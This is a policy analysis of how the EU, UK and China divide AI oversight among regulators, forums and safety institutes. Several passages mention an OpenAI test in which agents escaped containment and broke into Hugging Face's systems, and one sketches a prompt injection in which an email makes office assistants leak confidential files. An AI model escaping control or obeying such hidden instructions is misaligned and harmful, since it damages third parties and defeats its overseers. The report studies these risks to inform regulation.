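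Whether the exclusion applies may depend largely on which models took part. Stan reports that OpenAI's test involved its flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when the test ran, the exclusion fits it poorly, but it fits the internal prototype that OpenAI blames for most of the attack much better. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent that escaped.

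If the companies win on this point, the EU will have the same gap as the United States. National police could still investigate the break-ins as computer crime, but no AI authority in Europe could require a developer to contain a model it has not yet released. Legislators could close the gap with a short amendment applying the systemic-risk duties to internal testing, but they have just finished amending the Act and did not include one.

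### How the member states organised their half

The Act lets each country decide which authorities supervise AI systems, provided that they are independent and one serves as the single point of contact. At the national level, each country therefore faces the same choice between a lead agency and coordination among several.

Spain created a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the Act was final. The German government's draft law gave the central role to an existing regulator, the Federal Network Agency, which oversees telecoms and energy networks, and left financial services to the financial supervisor. Ireland divided the work among its existing regulators and planned a national AI Office to coordinate them. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reports that the government published the outline of the necessary bill in February 2026 and meant to have the office in place by August.

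Finland's proposal spread supervision across the most bodies. In *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act*, Parisini and Dervishaj (2025) list eleven Finnish bodies, including those for medicines, energy and workplace safety, that would supervise AI systems. They found that distributed designs like this were the most common among the countries that moved early. They suggest that deadlines were part of the reason, since a country can give an existing regulator new duties faster than it can build an agency.

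Parisini and Dervishaj also find that the more centralised designs are hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement of independence. Hungary planned an AI council under its economy minister, and Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency, which works under the prime minister's office. Both arrangements do make it clear to the public whom to blame. The study covers plans up to April 2025 and relies on formal documents, so it cannot show which design catches more harm. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, there will be little evidence on that before 2028.

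A more basic problem is that many member states were late in telling the Commission about their single point of contact. Only eight had done so by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites. This matters because a national authority that wants the AI Office to act against a developer's own product has to send its request through that contact point.

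### Banks and their existing supervisors

When the EU agreed the AI Act, policy insiders warned of a fight over authority between new AI regulators and the European Central Bank (ECB), which already checks the models that large banks use to measure risk. One policymaker thought the Commission's new role could conflict with that work, according to *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*.

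The final Act partly addressed the objection. It normally makes national financial supervisors responsible for high-risk AI that banks use in financial services, and requires them to pass relevant findings to the ECB. The omnibus kept AI systems that banks themselves provide outside the AI Office's authority.

An overlap remains where a large bank buys a credit-scoring tool from the company that developed the underlying model. The AI Office would supervise the developer, the national financial supervisor would check how the bank uses the tool, and the ECB would assess whether the tool makes the bank less sound. Because these checks differ, a bank could satisfy all three authorities, but the authorities could also disagree about whether the tool is reliable enough. The credit-scoring rules do not apply until December 2027, so it is not yet known whether they will.

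### Dividing responsibility between models and uses

The general case for the EU's division is about expertise. In the article *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, on the legal site Lawfare, MacCarthy (2023) argues that each industry's regulator should police AI in that industry. He also reports, without endorsing it, the case for a separate agency for general-purpose AI. Such an agency would need staff highly skilled in machine learning but little knowledge of particular businesses, and it could share its technical knowledge with the other regulators.

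The division works well when investigators can trace a harm to either the model or the product, but less well when the harm comes from how the two combine.

An attacker could exploit two office assistants from different companies, built on different models, by hiding an instruction in an email. The first assistant passes the instruction on in a routine message, and the second then sends out confidential files. The AI Office might find that both models met their legal requirements, and the national authorities might find nothing wrong with either product. A data protection authority could act if the files contained personal data, but nobody would be responsible for the way the assistants interact. National authorities can order changes to a dangerous high-risk product even if it complies with the rules, but an ordinary office assistant is not on the high-risk list.

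Companies that modify a model create another gap. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computing power than that. The original developer may never learn of the change, and the company that made it would answer to a national authority for its product only if the Act covers that product.

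## Coordinating existing regulators through a forum, as the UK does

Successive UK governments have left AI to the regulators that already oversee banks, medicines, broadcasting and personal data, and have encouraged them to coordinate. Ministers set out this policy most fully in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The UK, which left the EU in 2020, has not created an AI regulator or an equivalent of the EU's AI Office.

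The white paper gave regulators five principles to apply, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to introduce a statutory duty for regulators to take them into account, but Parliament has never enacted one. Ministers also rejected a single AI regulator because they thought it would add complexity and get in the way of regulators that already had the expertise.

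The case for this approach is strongest where AI does something that people used to do. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against a lender that treats borrowers unfairly, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. It knows the lending business, it can already investigate and fine firms, and it doesn't first have to show that the lender's software counts as AI. A new AI agency would often supervise the same firm for the same conduct.

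Existing regulators can also start sooner. In February 2024 ministers asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, and the regulators did so. H.R. 9925 in the US Congress would allow 180 days just to write the first rules. Publishing a plan is much easier than writing binding rules, but British regulators could enforce existing law in the meantime.

In its final report of May 2024, the House of Commons science committee endorsed regulation by sector but told the next government to be ready to legislate if that proved insufficient, according to Wired-Gov's summary, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The committee also thought that the £10 million ministers had offered to help regulators prepare for AI was far too little.

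The approach is weakest where no regulator is in charge. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in 2023 that nobody comprehensively oversees recruitment. Ministers planned to have a central government team look for such gaps, and acknowledged in the white paper that the regulators' own forum had not been created for that job. *An Ethical AI Future*, by the cross-party think tank Policy Connect, agreed with much of the white paper's analysis but found that its solutions neither removed the uncertainty businesses complained of nor managed the risks.

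### British AI law in late 2026

The government that wrote the white paper set strict conditions for legislating. According to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it would legislate if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if it doubted that all the relevant companies would honour voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Labour won the July 2024 election and promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but those requirements had not become law by early December 2026.

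The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It lists ten gaps, including no legal power to access models or halt their deployment, and no duty on developers to report incidents. Another gap is weak control over how developers use a model internally before release, which is how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face.

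Ministers have sent mixed signals about filling these gaps. The AI minister promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He noted that the early factory laws achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors. He concluded that government needs expert institutions as well as laws, which sounds like an argument for an AI regulator, but he then praised the AI Security Institute, which tests models and is not a regulator.

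That same month the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since ministers could keep a testing power in reserve without requiring tests of every model, but together they leave developers unsure whether their models will be tested.

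Reynolds's reason was that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so a law passed by Britain alone could cut the country off from the newest models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said this after a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister. The risk is real, because companies have delayed some AI products in the EU and Britain is a smaller market. But the large American developers still sell their models in the EU under much heavier rules than Britain is considering. Reynolds's argument is also about whether to have binding rules at all, so it would apply equally to rules that existing regulators enforced.

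### Tools for making agencies work together

If existing regulators keep their powers, much depends on what can make them cooperate. Freeman and Rossi describe the tools available in the United States. They rank kinds of consultation by how heavily each burdens the agency that wants to act, then discuss agreements, joint rules and direction by the president. The table gives one of their examples for each.

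| Tool | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal contact | Nothing | Officials from several departments met regularly over lunch for 25 years to compare notes |
| Optional consultation | Nothing, but the law expressly allows it | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies before registering a pesticide |
| Compulsory consultation | Asking before acting | Agencies must consult the federal wildlife services about major actions that could threaten protected species |
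| Public reply | Publishing the other agency's comments with an answer | The EPA must do this when the agriculture secretary comments on its pesticide rules |
| Default position | Following the other agency's advice unless it conflicts with the law | The federal energy regulator must treat other agencies' advice on hydropower licences this way |
| Concurrence | Getting the other agency's agreement | The Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement to its rules on coal-mining waste |
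| Memorandum of understanding | Keeping a written promise that courts generally won't enforce | Nine agencies agreed in 2009 on how to review power lines across federal land |
| Joint rule | Writing one set of standards together | The EPA and the road safety agency set standards for new cars in 2010 |
| Central direction | Answering to the president's staff | A White House office reviews executive agencies' significant rules and shows them to other agencies |

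A coordination tool can have more force than its formal requirements suggest. Consulting the wildlife services is only a procedural requirement, but an agency that ignores their advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so the services come close to having a veto.

Federal permits for power lines show how weak a memorandum can be. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays, told the Energy Department to coordinate the permits. The department signed a memorandum with eight other agencies the next year, but almost nothing changed, and companies still had to apply to one agency after another. In 2009 the agencies negotiated a second memorandum that named a lead agency for each type of project, set deadlines and provided for one shared record. Freeman and Rossi add that even a detailed memorandum can fail if one unhappy agency stops cooperating.

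The car standards went much better. Manufacturers faced fuel economy standards from the road safety agency, greenhouse gas standards from the EPA, and California's own rules. The two federal agencies worked under different statutes, and only one, for example, could let a manufacturer pay a fine instead of complying. Their staff met often, sometimes daily, and wrote a single programme with a separate path for small manufacturers. This was an unusually favourable case, though, because both agencies already had the power to regulate cars and the president had publicly announced what he wanted. Joint rules made up only 3.9% of federal rules in 2010.

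*When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* reports that US agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily, with no formal requirement from Congress or the president. Freeman and Rossi accept that voluntary coordination can work when agencies see something to gain and face few obstacles. When agencies are in serious conflict, they think success requires a "designated ultimate arbiter".

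Biber (2012), a law professor replying to Freeman and Rossi, welcomed their attention to coordination but called decision-making by many agencies a fundamental problem. He argued that a government must always choose how far to combine issues in one agency or split them among several. Better coordination tools reduce the drawbacks of splitting, but the government still has to make that choice.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

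Britain's main coordinating body for digital matters is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which three regulators founded in 2020:

- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) promotes competition and enforces consumer law.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law across the economy.
- Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting and online safety.

The FCA joined them in 2021. The forum is voluntary. No statute created it, and it has no legal powers of its own.

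The four chief executives direct the forum and take turns chairing it. It has its own chief executive and a small central team, but relies heavily on its members for staff and money. In Freeman and Rossi's terms, it is an organised form of informal contact. Parliament has separately imposed a few stronger duties on the forum's members. For example, Ofcom must consult the Information Commissioner when it drafts codes of practice on online safety.

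The forum has given its clearest account of costs and staff time for a trial advice service, the AI and Digital Hub. It offered companies free, informal advice about new products that fell under at least two of the four regulators. A query went through these steps:

1. The company described its product and its regulatory problem.
2. Policy and legal specialists from the regulators worked with the company to sharpen the question.
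3. One lead regulator took charge of the reply, and the others contributed their parts.
4. Every regulator involved approved the text through its own internal procedure.
5. The forum published some of the replies as anonymous case studies.

Directors from each regulator met every two weeks to settle problems. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the Hub received 30 applications in the year from April 2024. Nine companies got a full reply and 11 got partial help. The other 10 did not meet the criteria or dropped out.

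The target for a reply was eight weeks, but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days, or roughly 13 to 24 weeks. The forum says this was partly because some companies struggled to frame their questions, meetings were hard to schedule, and the regulators were still writing some of the relevant guidance. The regulators also had different approval procedures and different views of how much risk to take. They were still working towards fully unified replies when the trial ended.

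The Hub cost £1,269,248 including set-up, or about £63,000 for each company it helped. This overstates what a permanent service would cost per company, because a trial has to build its website and procedures from scratch and few companies knew this one existed. About £803,000 went on staff during the year of operation.

Outside evaluators praised how the four regulators ran the project and recommended continuing it on a modestly larger scale. They found that the advice had influenced companies' decisions. One company made the UK its priority market after hearing from the Hub, and another said that without the advice it would have launched without knowing what rules existed. The regulators reported that by the end they trusted each other more and were more willing to share early drafts.

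The Hub is decent evidence that four willing regulators can give a company one coordinated answer, if the company can wait. It is much weaker evidence of how regulators would handle disagreements or emergencies, because its advice was not binding and nobody had to take part. The Hub was not meant for emergencies, and having every regulator sign off separately would not suit one.

### One shopping assistant, four regulators

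After the trial, the forum planned to keep offering informal advice but to put more emphasis on discussing particular topics with industry. It called the new programme the Thematic Innovation Hub and began with AI agents. The DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) asked companies and civil society groups which regulatory problems agents were causing. According to Financial Institutions News' *DRCF calls for views on Agentic AI and regulatory challenges* (2025), the forum did not intend to answer individual points with advice or guidance this time. It used the responses in its own research and scheduled further discussions in London and Edinburgh for February 2026, according to the DRCF's *Thematic Innovation Hub* page.

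The result was the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which the forum published in March. Its best example is a shop's customer assistant that recommends products, arranges deliveries and gives refunds by itself. All four regulators could have an interest in it:

- The ICO would ask how the assistant uses customers' data, and whether a person is meaningfully involved when it makes an important decision such as offering credit.
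- The FCA could step in if it recommends store credit or insurance.
- Ofcom's rules might apply if it searches several websites, since it could then count as a search service under the Online Safety Act.
- The CMA would look at whether it blocks refunds or steers customers away from better offers, and whether it colludes with other shops' pricing agents.

A forum is clearly useful here because each regulator already has powers over part of the product, and the shop needs to know how the four sets of rules fit together. The regulators agree that existing law applies to agents and that a company remains responsible for what its agent does. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* is more pessimistic, and treats the same work as evidence that agents expose gaps that sector-by-sector regulation was not designed to close.

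Both readings are partly right, because the forum deliberately covered only risks that its members have a mandate to address. It acknowledged that AI agents may raise broader societal and environmental concerns, but left these out. It also warned that more capable agents might bypass technical constraints and human oversight. But it mainly discussed how this could make it harder to work out who is responsible under existing law, whereas a body in charge of loss of control would want to know how to prevent it.

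The forum's plans for 2026/27 also reflect its members' interests. They cover consumer robots, everyday consumer experience, public attitudes to AI and new ways for people to interact with digital services. These are sensible subjects for four regulators that mostly protect consumers and markets, but they do not include AI models escaping during testing.

### What the four could do about an escaped agent

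Suppose a laboratory in London had run OpenAI's July test, and its agents had broken into another company's computers. Each member of the forum would have a claim to part of the case at most:

| Regulator | Could act on | Could not act on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICO | Personal data that the agents took or exposed | Poor containment that involved no personal data |
| Ofcom | Failures by a telecoms company or online service that it regulates | A model still in the laboratory |
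| FCA | Failures by a financial firm caught up in the attack | The laboratory, unless it was itself a financial firm |
| CMA | Misleading claims to consumers, or abuse of market power | The danger posed by the test |

Of the four regulators, the ICO has the strongest claim to authority over frontier development, because data protection law applies when a developer trains a model on personal data. But that authority extends only to the handling of personal data. A developer could follow every data protection rule and still run a thousand capable hacking agents in a poorly contained environment. None of the four has a general power to decide whether developing a frontier model is safe, to require a developer to contain one, or to stop a test.

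Outside the forum, the police could investigate the break-in as computer crime, and the AI Security Institute could offer its expertise. But developers work with the institute voluntarily, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that this does not guarantee that they will disclose incidents. The government's proposed clause could change this if Parliament passes it, depending on who uses the new powers and whether those powers cover internal testing. For now, no one in the UK government owns the risk of losing control of an AI system during development.

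The forum also cannot bind a member that disagrees. Its work on agents shows how a dispute could arise. Companies told the forum that competition, which the CMA promotes, depends on letting customers move their data easily from one agent to another. The ICO has to make sure that an agent uses no more personal data than it needs. These aims are usually compatible, and the regulators have good reason to compromise. If they failed to, the forum could not impose a compromise, and the companies would have to follow both regulators or go to court.

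### Proposals to give the forum legal powers

The most developed proposal came from the House of Lords communications committee in December 2021. Its report, *Digital regulation: joined-up and accountable*, recommended putting the forum on a statutory footing, with an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts by directing its members. The committee also wanted regulators to have a duty to cooperate and more of them to join the forum.

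The members had been more cautious. Earlier that year they told ministers they were interested in targeted changes, such as making it easier to share information, but valued the forum's flexibility. The government did not adopt the committee's plan. The forum has held discussions with other regulators, including the Bank of England and the Gambling Commission, to widen its reach without changing its membership.

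The members have some reason to be cautious. Parliament gave each regulator its own duties and made it independent so that nobody could easily overrule it. If a forum could direct the ICO to give way to the CMA, it would in effect decide how much privacy to trade for competition, and people could reasonably object that nobody had elected it to do so. A duty to publish disagreements, like the EPA's duty to publish comments on its pesticide rules, would be a milder remedy. Parliament could then see where two regulators were deadlocked and settle the matter itself.

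Other proposals go beyond the forum. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has put forward a bill to create an AI Authority that would align regulators' approaches and look for gaps in their responsibilities. A Lords committee that studied large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, wanted some regulators to have stronger powers to investigate and punish companies, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker complained that ministers were passing cybersecurity laws that covered all sectors but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

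Three months later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went furthest. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists fragmented regulation as one of the problems with existing protections. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain. The committee's 20 recommendations include duties on companies that develop AI as well as those that use it, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (2026).

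These proposals address different weaknesses. Giving the forum power to direct its members would settle disputes between them, but a statutory forum of the same four regulators would still have no authority over frontier AI development. Adding members would help with AI in hospitals or workplaces, where other regulators have powers, but would do little about loss of control, because no regulator has powers over that risk. To give it an owner, Parliament would have to give a particular body powers over development by law. That body could then join the forum, which would be a good place to work out how its rules fit with data protection and competition law.

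### Similar forums in Australia and the Netherlands

Australia copied the British model closely. In 2022 its competition, privacy, media and online safety regulators formed the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, which shares information and publishes joint papers, including one on large language models. The forum leaves each member's legal powers unchanged, so it has the same strengths and gap as the British one.

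In the Netherlands, the regulators for competition, data protection, financial markets and the media have run a similar platform since 2021. The Dutch government has also given the data protection authority a wider task, and since 2023 a department there has coordinated the oversight of algorithms and published a regular report on their risks across the economy. The department cannot give orders to other regulators, but its job includes noticing risks that they might miss. The Dutch forum has less need than the British one to deal with frontier models, because the EU's AI Office supervises those.

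## China's Cyberspace Administration as lead regulator among ministries

Unlike Britain, China has a lead regulator for AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), but it shares authority with several ministries. The CAC has written most of the country's binding AI rules and decides which chatbots companies may release to the public. Other ministries sign many of those rules and keep their own powers over industry, research and crime.

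The CAC is both a state agency and a Communist Party office, or "one body with two nameplates", as The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) puts it. Under its state name, it issues regulations and penalises companies. Under its party name, it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a committee of senior leaders that directs internet policy. The party raised the committee from a "leading group" to a commission in a 2018 reorganisation, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator*. Xi Jinping used to chair it. His chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* by Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

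### From news feeds to chatbots

The CAC grew out of the party's propaganda bureaucracy and began regulating AI through its control of online content. Its first rules on algorithms stem from worries about Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. The app threatened the party's ability to set a single narrative and pick the stories people saw (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Face-swapping videos then drew regulators' attention to deepfakes. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and its rules on deepfakes in January 2023.

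Carnegie Endowment (2022) compared the CAC with two other bodies trying to shape AI policy: a think tank under the industry ministry, which was developing tests for "trustworthy AI", and the science ministry, which favoured ethics principles and review boards. It judged the CAC's moves the strongest and most immediately influential. The CAC probably had an advantage because it already regulated internet companies and could give them orders, while the others mainly offered tests and advice.

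### The 2023 measures on generative AI

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI under its own name. The strict draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned material.

Seven bodies signed the final version of the measures that July: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023, according to China Daily. They ask companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and drop the draft's three-month deadline. China's leaders were alarmed at how far the country had fallen behind the United States in AI, which may have done more to soften the rules than the extra signatories did.

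The measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost every general chatbot. For a company with its own model, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The company tests the model against a standard from TC260, a technical committee that works under the CAC.
2. It submits the results to the cyberspace office of its province, along with details of its training data and its list of blocked keywords.
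3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model itself.
4. The national CAC makes the final decision and publishes the names of approved services.
5. The company displays the model's name and filing number in its product.

The company also enters its algorithm in a separate CAC registry. A business that builds on someone else's approved model only has to register with its local office.

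By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert puts the total at 796 on 28 February 2026, with another 481 applications registered locally. The CAC can probably keep up with this volume, more than one national filing a day in 2025, because provincial offices do the first review and the tests are standardised.

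Each of the agencies that signed the measures enforces them within its existing powers, but the CAC usually leads. It can take down a service that has not filed, and is more likely to do so if the service has many users or produces illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. App stores must check that AI companion services comply before listing them, and a companion service with a million registered users must undergo a further security assessment. Serious cases go to the police and the courts. The founder of one companion app, Alien Chat, faced criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated.

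The CAC's history shows most clearly in what triggers a filing. China's measures require one if a service could sway the public, whereas the EU's AI Act and H.R. 9925 rely mainly on computing power. A modest chatbot therefore needs approval, even though a far more capable model that a laboratory uses only internally does not. The tests have the same emphasis. TC260's 2024 version lists 31 risks, which start with content that violates "core socialist values" and do not include loss of control. It also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer.

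### Powers that other bodies hold

Sheehan's guide gives the fullest account of the roles of bodies other than the CAC. TC260 and CNCERT, the last two bodies in the table, work under the CAC.

| Body | Role in AI |
| --- | --- |
| NDRC | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy between ministries and leads the "AI+" plan to spread the use of AI |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses; its institutes set standards and test systems |
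| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds major research and advises party leaders on where the technology is heading |
| Ministry of Public Security | Enforces criminal law |
| Ministry of State Security | Takes part in testing models for cyber risks, alongside its foreign intelligence work |
| TC260 | Writes technical standards for AI safety |
| CNCERT | Coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents |

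The NDRC is the CAC's most important counterpart. After ChatGPT appeared, party leaders apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across the government. They never announced this, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or whether it works well. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second, after the CAC, among the signatories of important AI rules, which is the visible sign of this role.

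A single product can still draw in several agencies. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026, the industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. More than a month later, in mid-March, CNCERT warned that attackers could take over the agent through hidden instructions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, describes these warnings as stages in a wider response by several agencies.

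Outsiders see little of the rivalry between these bodies, and Sheehan calls parts of his account informed speculation. Two episodes are reasonably well documented. In 2023 the government created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to get more economic use out of data, and gave it some of the CAC's powers. Its first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise. The following year, agencies competed for control of a planned AI safety institute. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, and people in China told Sheehan that it comes under the NDRC. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expected the association to face substantial challenges at home.

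China's party leadership can settle such disputes because all the agencies answer to it. It can move a power from one agency to another without waiting for a court or an opposition party. Britain's forum of regulators has no equivalent authority above it. Another country could copy the division of work between the CAC and the ministries, but it would need one-party rule to settle disputes this way. Even in China, the leadership does not always act quickly or decisively. The contest over the safety institute lasted months, and it is unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members.

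### The AI law that has not arrived

A comprehensive AI law could settle more of these questions in public. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. Lawmakers meanwhile added AI provisions to existing laws, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes. The CAC also slowed down after its generative AI rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the agency kept its influence through TC260's guidance instead of new binding law.

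The idea revived at the end of July 2026, when an NDRC spokesman promised to speed up work on an AI law, according to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Another NDRC official repeated the promise on 3 November and described the planned law as basic and comprehensive. China still had no national AI law then, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the national legislature's standing committee passed several laws and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among those passed.

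The NDRC, whose main job is economic growth, made both promises. That does not prove the NDRC would be in charge under the law, but the CAC's lead is not guaranteed. Carnegie Endowment (2023) research had already suggested that the CAC's position might weaken as AI rules moved beyond online content.

### Who must act on loss of control

Chinese leaders and officials now talk openly about loss of control. Xi raised it at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Experts in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* said this was his first known reference to it as a risk specific to AI, but they doubted that he meant quite what AI safety researchers mean by it. MIRI, a US research group that favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, is more hopeful in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which also quotes Xi on the need for warning and emergency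 response systems. In September the CAC itself flagged the risk, according to the headline of a brief in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

The most detailed official treatment is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, from September 2025, says that people should keep the final say over AI systems at critical stages, and suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also proposes a scale for grading risks, which the regulators of each industry can adapt, based on how intelligent a system is, how people use it, and how widely. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, stress that the document is not binding, but they expect China to turn such guidance into standards and rules much faster than the United States does. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 produced a plan for the standards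 needed to implement it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier version in September 2026. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress could escape human control. The framework adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, and also calls innovation the top priority. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), government departments are to improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies build safety into every stage of a product's life. In the same report, an official from a CAC technical centre conceded that China needs better coordination on risks that cut across fields such as data security and privacy.

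The new version is still guidance. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a legal scholar interviewed on state television compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. That gives companies a reason to follow it, but it does not oblige any agency to use it.

China's emergency planning does not clearly fill the gap. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats the country's long-established emergency plans, institutions and laws as a foundation for handling AI catastrophes. High-level plans for public safety and emergencies mentioned AI safety in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. But according to Concordia AI, guidelines that September on responding to AI emergencies barely touched on frontier model risks, and the AI clause that lawmakers added to the Cybersecurity Law created no binding duties. Lawmakers amended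 the Emergency Response Law in November 2026, though Xinhua does not link the change to AI.

If a laboratory in Beijing had run OpenAI's July test, the filing system would not have covered it, because the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Chinese government might still have reacted faster than the American government did. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, the platform under attack would have had to report a serious incident within hours, and CNCERT could have helped with the defence. If the CAC had then told the laboratory to switch its agents off, the laboratory would almost certainly have obeyed, whatever the legal basis. The CAC could therefore stop an escape once it knew of one, but no Chinese body appears to have an explicit duty to make laboratories contain their models beforehand.

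The CAC's background in propaganda seems to explain part of this gap. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators still concentrate on content and information security, and that frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, so a risk that the regulator does not test for may get little attention from anyone. But controlling political content is a priority for the whole party leadership, which might have given the same orders to an agency with roots in engineering. Doubts about the risk also play a part. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

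The CAC's remit has also expanded more easily than its history would suggest. Over roughly two years it has grown to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents, and Sheehan expects a new TC260 working group on AI safety to become important for frontier risks. TC260 has proposed eight standards for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two. Its report on agents deals mainly with problems such as data leaks, but Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* points to safeguards for limiting an agent's autonomy and intervening in a running system. Because the CAC already tests models before release, it could add a test for loss of control by changing a technical standard, without setting up a new agency. Covering models that are never released to the public would require changing the regulatory measures themselves.

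Even then, the CAC would own the risk in a different sense from an American or European regulator, because it answers to the party commission above it, mostly in private. The legislature can formally remove ministers, but when it removed the industry minister, Li Lecheng, in November, Xinhua gave no reason. If a Chinese model escaped, party leaders would know whom to blame, but the public might never learn what went wrong.

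## Giving AI safety institutes a wider mandate

Britain and the United States each already have a safety institute that tests frontier models but cannot give companies orders. Some campaigners want to give these institutes more authority instead of creating a new regulator.

The main advantage of widening an existing institute's mandate is speed. A new regulator would have to recruit testers, design tests and get access to unreleased models before it could judge any of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been doing this work since 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 frontier systems that AISI studied in about its first two years. The EU, by contrast, first gave its AI Office strong powers and then looked for enough people to use them.

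Giving an existing institute any new power over developers requires a law, which can take as long to pass as a law creating a new agency. Widening the institute's mandate saves time after the law passes, because the institute could start using its powers almost at once.

### Mandates, money and access

AISI is a research organisation that ministers set up inside a government department, without a statute. It grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It can test models, publish what it finds, fund outside research and advise ministers, but it has no power to demand access to a model, fine a developer or delay a release.

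Companies give AISI access by agreement, and the record is mixed. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs raised concerns about reports that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, although they had agreed to at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons that the institute had "engaged" with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model, though that could mean much less than full access.

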